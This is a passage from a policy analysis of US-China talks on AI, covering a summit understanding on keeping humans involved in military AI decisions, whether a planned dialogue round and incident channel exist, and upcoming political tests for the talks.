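| Reference to AI | Only from the surrounding passage | Explicit, as "SI" |
| Form | Nearly identical sentences in two written readouts | A television interview |
| Governments that published it | Two | None |
| Officials who attested to it | The US national security adviser, in addition to both readouts | The US Treasury secretary |

The wider scope would matter if it were firm, because Lima left out conventional weapons. But Bessent gave more than one version of the rule. In one, humans take part in any military decision that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without an order, since a sailor would be too slow. The first version seems to prohibit using these guns in automatic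 mode. The second would permit it, and would also let a drone choose and attack a single truck on its own, provided a person had launched the operation.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who presses a button when the computer recommends it is involved. The Lima agreement at least specified a decision that a human must make.

In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is a remark by an official, the weakest kind of summit result. A later American president could drop it without contradicting any document, and a Chinese official could truthfully say that Beijing had never published it. One sentence in both governments' accounts of the next summit would give it the same standing as what was agreed in Lima.

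### Did the November round take place?

No public record seems to show that the dialogue took place. Neither government is known to have announced a date, a place or a delegation. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not given a separate date for the dialogue. A week later, five days after the presidents met, Caixin still described it as set for November.

There are at least three explanations. Officials may have met without announcing it, which would be unusual for a dialogue that both governments had advertised. They may have missed the date. Or the governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. Bessent had said before the meeting that it would advance the dialogue, and the September texts provided only for an "exchange", which could cover a conversation between the presidents or between Bessent and He on the same trip.

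Under the third explanation, both governments could say they had kept their word, but they would not meet the durability test's fourth standard, which requires working meetings without the leaders. The record on trade is clearer. BigGo Finance gives 13 November as the date of the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which began with the same series of summits.

There is also no public report that the incident channel is operating, that anyone has tested it or that either government has sent a message through it. It has no published deadline, so it isn't late. The two governments could be building it quietly, and an early test might never become public. But officials who had agreed on a contact point and a threshold would have had good reason to say so in Shenzhen, where both presidents wanted results to announce.

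Experts planned further ahead despite the lack of news. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but points out that a system for reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent had asked for much the same in New York, so if the governments hold a round of talks, they could begin quickly on at least this subject.

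### The tests ahead

The first test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in the year. Reuters reported that they would probably have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. That leaves little time for AI, and a serious dispute over trade would end the AI talks too. But Trump will be the host and will want a result to announce. The summit also gives officials a deadline for naming the offices that will run the channel, and it is the easiest occasion for both governments to publish a sentence on military AI.

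The truce runs out in January 2027. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, wrote that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but a later and more reliable Reuters report treats its extension as undecided. If it lapses, tariffs could rise again, and each country could bring back the export controls it suspended under the Busan truce. Bessent and He would then spend their time on a trade dispute like the one that ended the cyber dialogue in 2018. A longer extension would protect the AI talks better than another two-month one, because officials could meet when no trade deadline was close.

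A new US Congress also takes office in January, after elections that Caixin called a "blue wave" for the Democrats. Democrats are not reliably friendlier to the talks. Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, predicted that an AI channel would lead to theft. Congress could also write chip restrictions into law, which would prevent the president from relaxing them as part of a bargain.

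Other bills might help. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. With such a law, an American negotiator could tell Beijing what Washington would do about a dangerous system, which none can do now. None of the three has passed, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the old Congress ends on 3 January. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

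Outsiders may also learn through Congress whether the channel has a procedure. If the Treasury ran the channel, the disclosure law would probably require the State Department to send Congress any written procedure, but the law's exemption for intelligence agencies might apply if Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ran it.

The Chinese Communist Party will hold its next congress in 2027, probably in the autumn, and choose its leadership for the following five years. Xi will be 74 and faces no term limit. If he stays, the talks will still have a leader who has endorsed them since 2023, and Chan calls that kind of "green light from the top" essential for Chinese officials. The people below Xi are less secure. He Lifeng, for example, will be 72, four years past the customary retirement age for the party's top bodies. Ambitious officials also have little to gain from telling Americans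 about a Chinese accident in the months before a congress.

He Lifeng's departure would not necessarily interrupt the talks right away. His predecessor in the trade talks, Liu He, lost his seat on the Politburo in October 2022 but remained vice premier until March 2023, and he met US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen in Zurich during those months. A similar handover would give China until about March 2028 to introduce a successor. The handover would go more smoothly if a named ministry already ran the dialogue and its officials stayed in their posts.

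Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and Bessent may leave well before then. The next president could come from either party, and both candidates may have promised to be tougher on China. The cyber hotline and its guidelines survived the 2017 change of president for a time, but the Geneva talks left almost nothing for the new administration to keep in 2025. Officials would therefore be wise to have a written procedure ready before the next handover.

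The years after the first ten weeks may be harder, because the presidents are unlikely to meet as often. The only AI session on record took place four days before a summit, and every public statement about the next one linked it to another summit. A meeting of specialists in spring 2027, with no presidential visit to prepare for, would be better evidence of a working arrangement than anything the two governments announced in Washington or Shenzhen.
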